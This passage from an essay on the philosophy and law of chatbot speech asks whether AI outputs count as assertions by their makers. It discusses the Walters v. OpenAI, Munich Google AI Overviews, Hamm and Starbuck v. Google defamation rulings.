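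Mallory offers no data on how many users are playing along. He argues that make-believe is the best explanation of cases like the secretary's, and asks readers to consider how they deal with ticket-booking systems. Researchers could test whether users are pretending by reminding them that nobody was speaking and seeing how they respond. The theatregoer, given a similar reminder, will readily agree that no one died. If users still insist that the chatbot or the company lied to them, then they weren't just pretending.

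### Wrong readings

The philosopher Ernest Sosa, quoted by Mallory, describes using an instrument as asking it a question. On this description, someone who puts a thermometer in a room asks it the temperature, and the thermometer is reliable if it tends to answer correctly. Mallory regards this as make-believe too, but the comparison with instruments works without pretence. A thermometer that shows 30 degrees in a 20-degree room gives a wrong reading, even though nobody has claimed that the room is at 30 degrees.

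Suppose the manufacturer has printed "accurate to within half a degree" on the box. The manufacturer is asserting something about the thermometer, not the room. A company might similarly claim that its chatbot answers 95 per cent of questions about the history of logic correctly. If careful tests confirm the figure and the Peano sentence is among the other 5 per cent, the sentence is false but the company's claim is true, and nobody has asserted a falsehood. If the company had instead promised that every answer was correct, it would have vouched for the Peano sentence, as the police department did for its fines. So the proxy account can be right about some chatbots and the instrument account about others, depending on how companies present them.

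The comparison with instruments is weaker for trust. A thermometer measures only one thing, and anyone can check it against another thermometer. Users can infer little about a chatbot's reliability on tax law from its record on the history of logic. Mallory lists what she would need to know, including how reliable the system's data is, how much the system distorts that data and whether the system is more likely to produce true sentences than false ones, but few users know any of this.

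On the instrument account, if the student challenges the Peano sentence and the chatbot produces a paragraph supporting it, she has only taken a second reading with the same instrument. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't hold when the paragraph contains something she can check for herself, such as a proof or a page reference to Gödel's 1931 paper.

### Whose statement is it in court?

In a defamation case, a court has to decide whether the defendant published a false statement of fact about someone. It also considers whether the defendant was at fault and whether the statement did damage. A company can therefore win even if its chatbot's output was a false statement of fact.

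*Walters v. OpenAI* began when a journalist called Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. According to the output, the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made this up. Walters sued, and on 19 May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI.

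Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff or events he took part in (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have understood ChatGPT's output that way. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". He was also using a version whose information predated the lawsuit.

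The court gave two further reasons, unrelated to whether the output stated facts. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent or acted with actual malice (knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is), and he admitted that he had suffered no damage. The court never gave a reasoned answer on whether OpenAI had published anything. OpenAI had argued earlier that ChatGPT's output isn't publication, but the court rejected its motion to dismiss without explanation, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

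Riehl's doubts are weak evidence that no one asserted anything. People who know a man is a habitual liar may check everything he tells them, but he is still making assertions. OpenAI's warnings are more relevant, because a speaker who says "I'm only guessing" claims less.

Munich Regional Court I (2026) decided more directly whose statement a false output was, in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays with its search results. When users searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", the overviews linked the publisher and a subsidiary to subscription traps and other dubious schemes. Google argued that these weren't its "allegations" because it only displayed other people's information automatically. The court held that the overviews were Google's own content. It issued a preliminary injunction forbidding Google to repeat most of the claims,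 with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

The system had mixed up the publishers with other companies that really were shady. The court found that none of the linked pages had connected the publishers to those companies, according to *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The bigram model credited Peano with incompleteness in much the same way. Since none of the sources had made the claim, Google couldn't say that it was only passing on someone else's, so if anyone made the claim, Google did.

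The court decided that the claim was Google's, but some of its reasons support holding Google liable better than they support thinking that Google asserted anything. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports the court's reasoning that Google must answer for what the system generates because it introduced the system and controls its algorithms. A dog's owner may have to answer for its bites for similar reasons, even though the dog did the biting. Another reason, described in PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, was that victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. That would be just as good a reason for an injunction if the overview were nobody's assertion.

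The way Google presented the overviews is better evidence that it made a claim. One began with "Yes", followed by a statement that the company was known for dubious practices. Vetrugno reports that the court saw a self-contained answer with no visible warning that it might be unreliable. Google replied that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links, but the court held that being able to check a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. A company that puts an unqualified answer on its own results page comes much closer to vouching for it than one that surrounds a chatbot with warnings. So the Munich and Georgia rulings don't conflict as sharply as their results suggest.

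A business that puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers is even more like the police department. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a German medical practice liable for misleading claims its chatbot made. DLA Piper reports in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) that the judges rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, and that a Canadian decision from 2024 supports the same conclusion. The Hamm ruling can be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg had already applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication.

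American law protects internet companies from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so search engines aren't normally liable for the pages they list. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that this protection doesn't cover an AI company whose program assembles a false accusation, word by word, from text that contains no such accusation. Under this argument, a company loses the protection if it helped to create the information, even if no one intended or believed the accusation. The company could therefore be the legal "speaker" of a sentence that no one has asserted in the philosophers' sense.

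The most recent American ruling is in *Starbuck v. Google*. The conservative commentator Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools invented many accusations against him, including sexual assault and a criminal record. Google doesn't contend that they are true. *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that a Delaware court refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. At this stage the court only had to decide whether Starbuck's allegations could conceivably be true, so it hasn't found that the outputs stated facts. It didn't follow *Walters* because the Georgia court had ruled after collecting evidence about what Riehl knew. It also noted that Delaware plaintiffs don't have to prove that anyone believed the statement, and it postponed considering Google's warnings to users. *Defamation by AI Hallucination*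 (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's theory of how to prove actual malice, which concerns Google's fault.

Starbuck alleges that two people asked him whether what they had read was true. The court inferred that they hadn't dismissed it immediately. If the allegation is correct, it also suggests that they weren't treating what they read as fiction, because people don't usually ask whether something they regard as fiction is true.

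Starbuck relied partly on another output to show that other people had received the false statements. According to that output, Google's AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe the same system he accused of constantly getting things wrong. The court didn't treat the output simply as an admission by Google, which is what it looks like if the company speaks through its AI. It reasoned that the system might track its users, might have counted them correctly and might have produced the figure without improper manipulation by Starbuck. One would check the same things before relying on an instrument.
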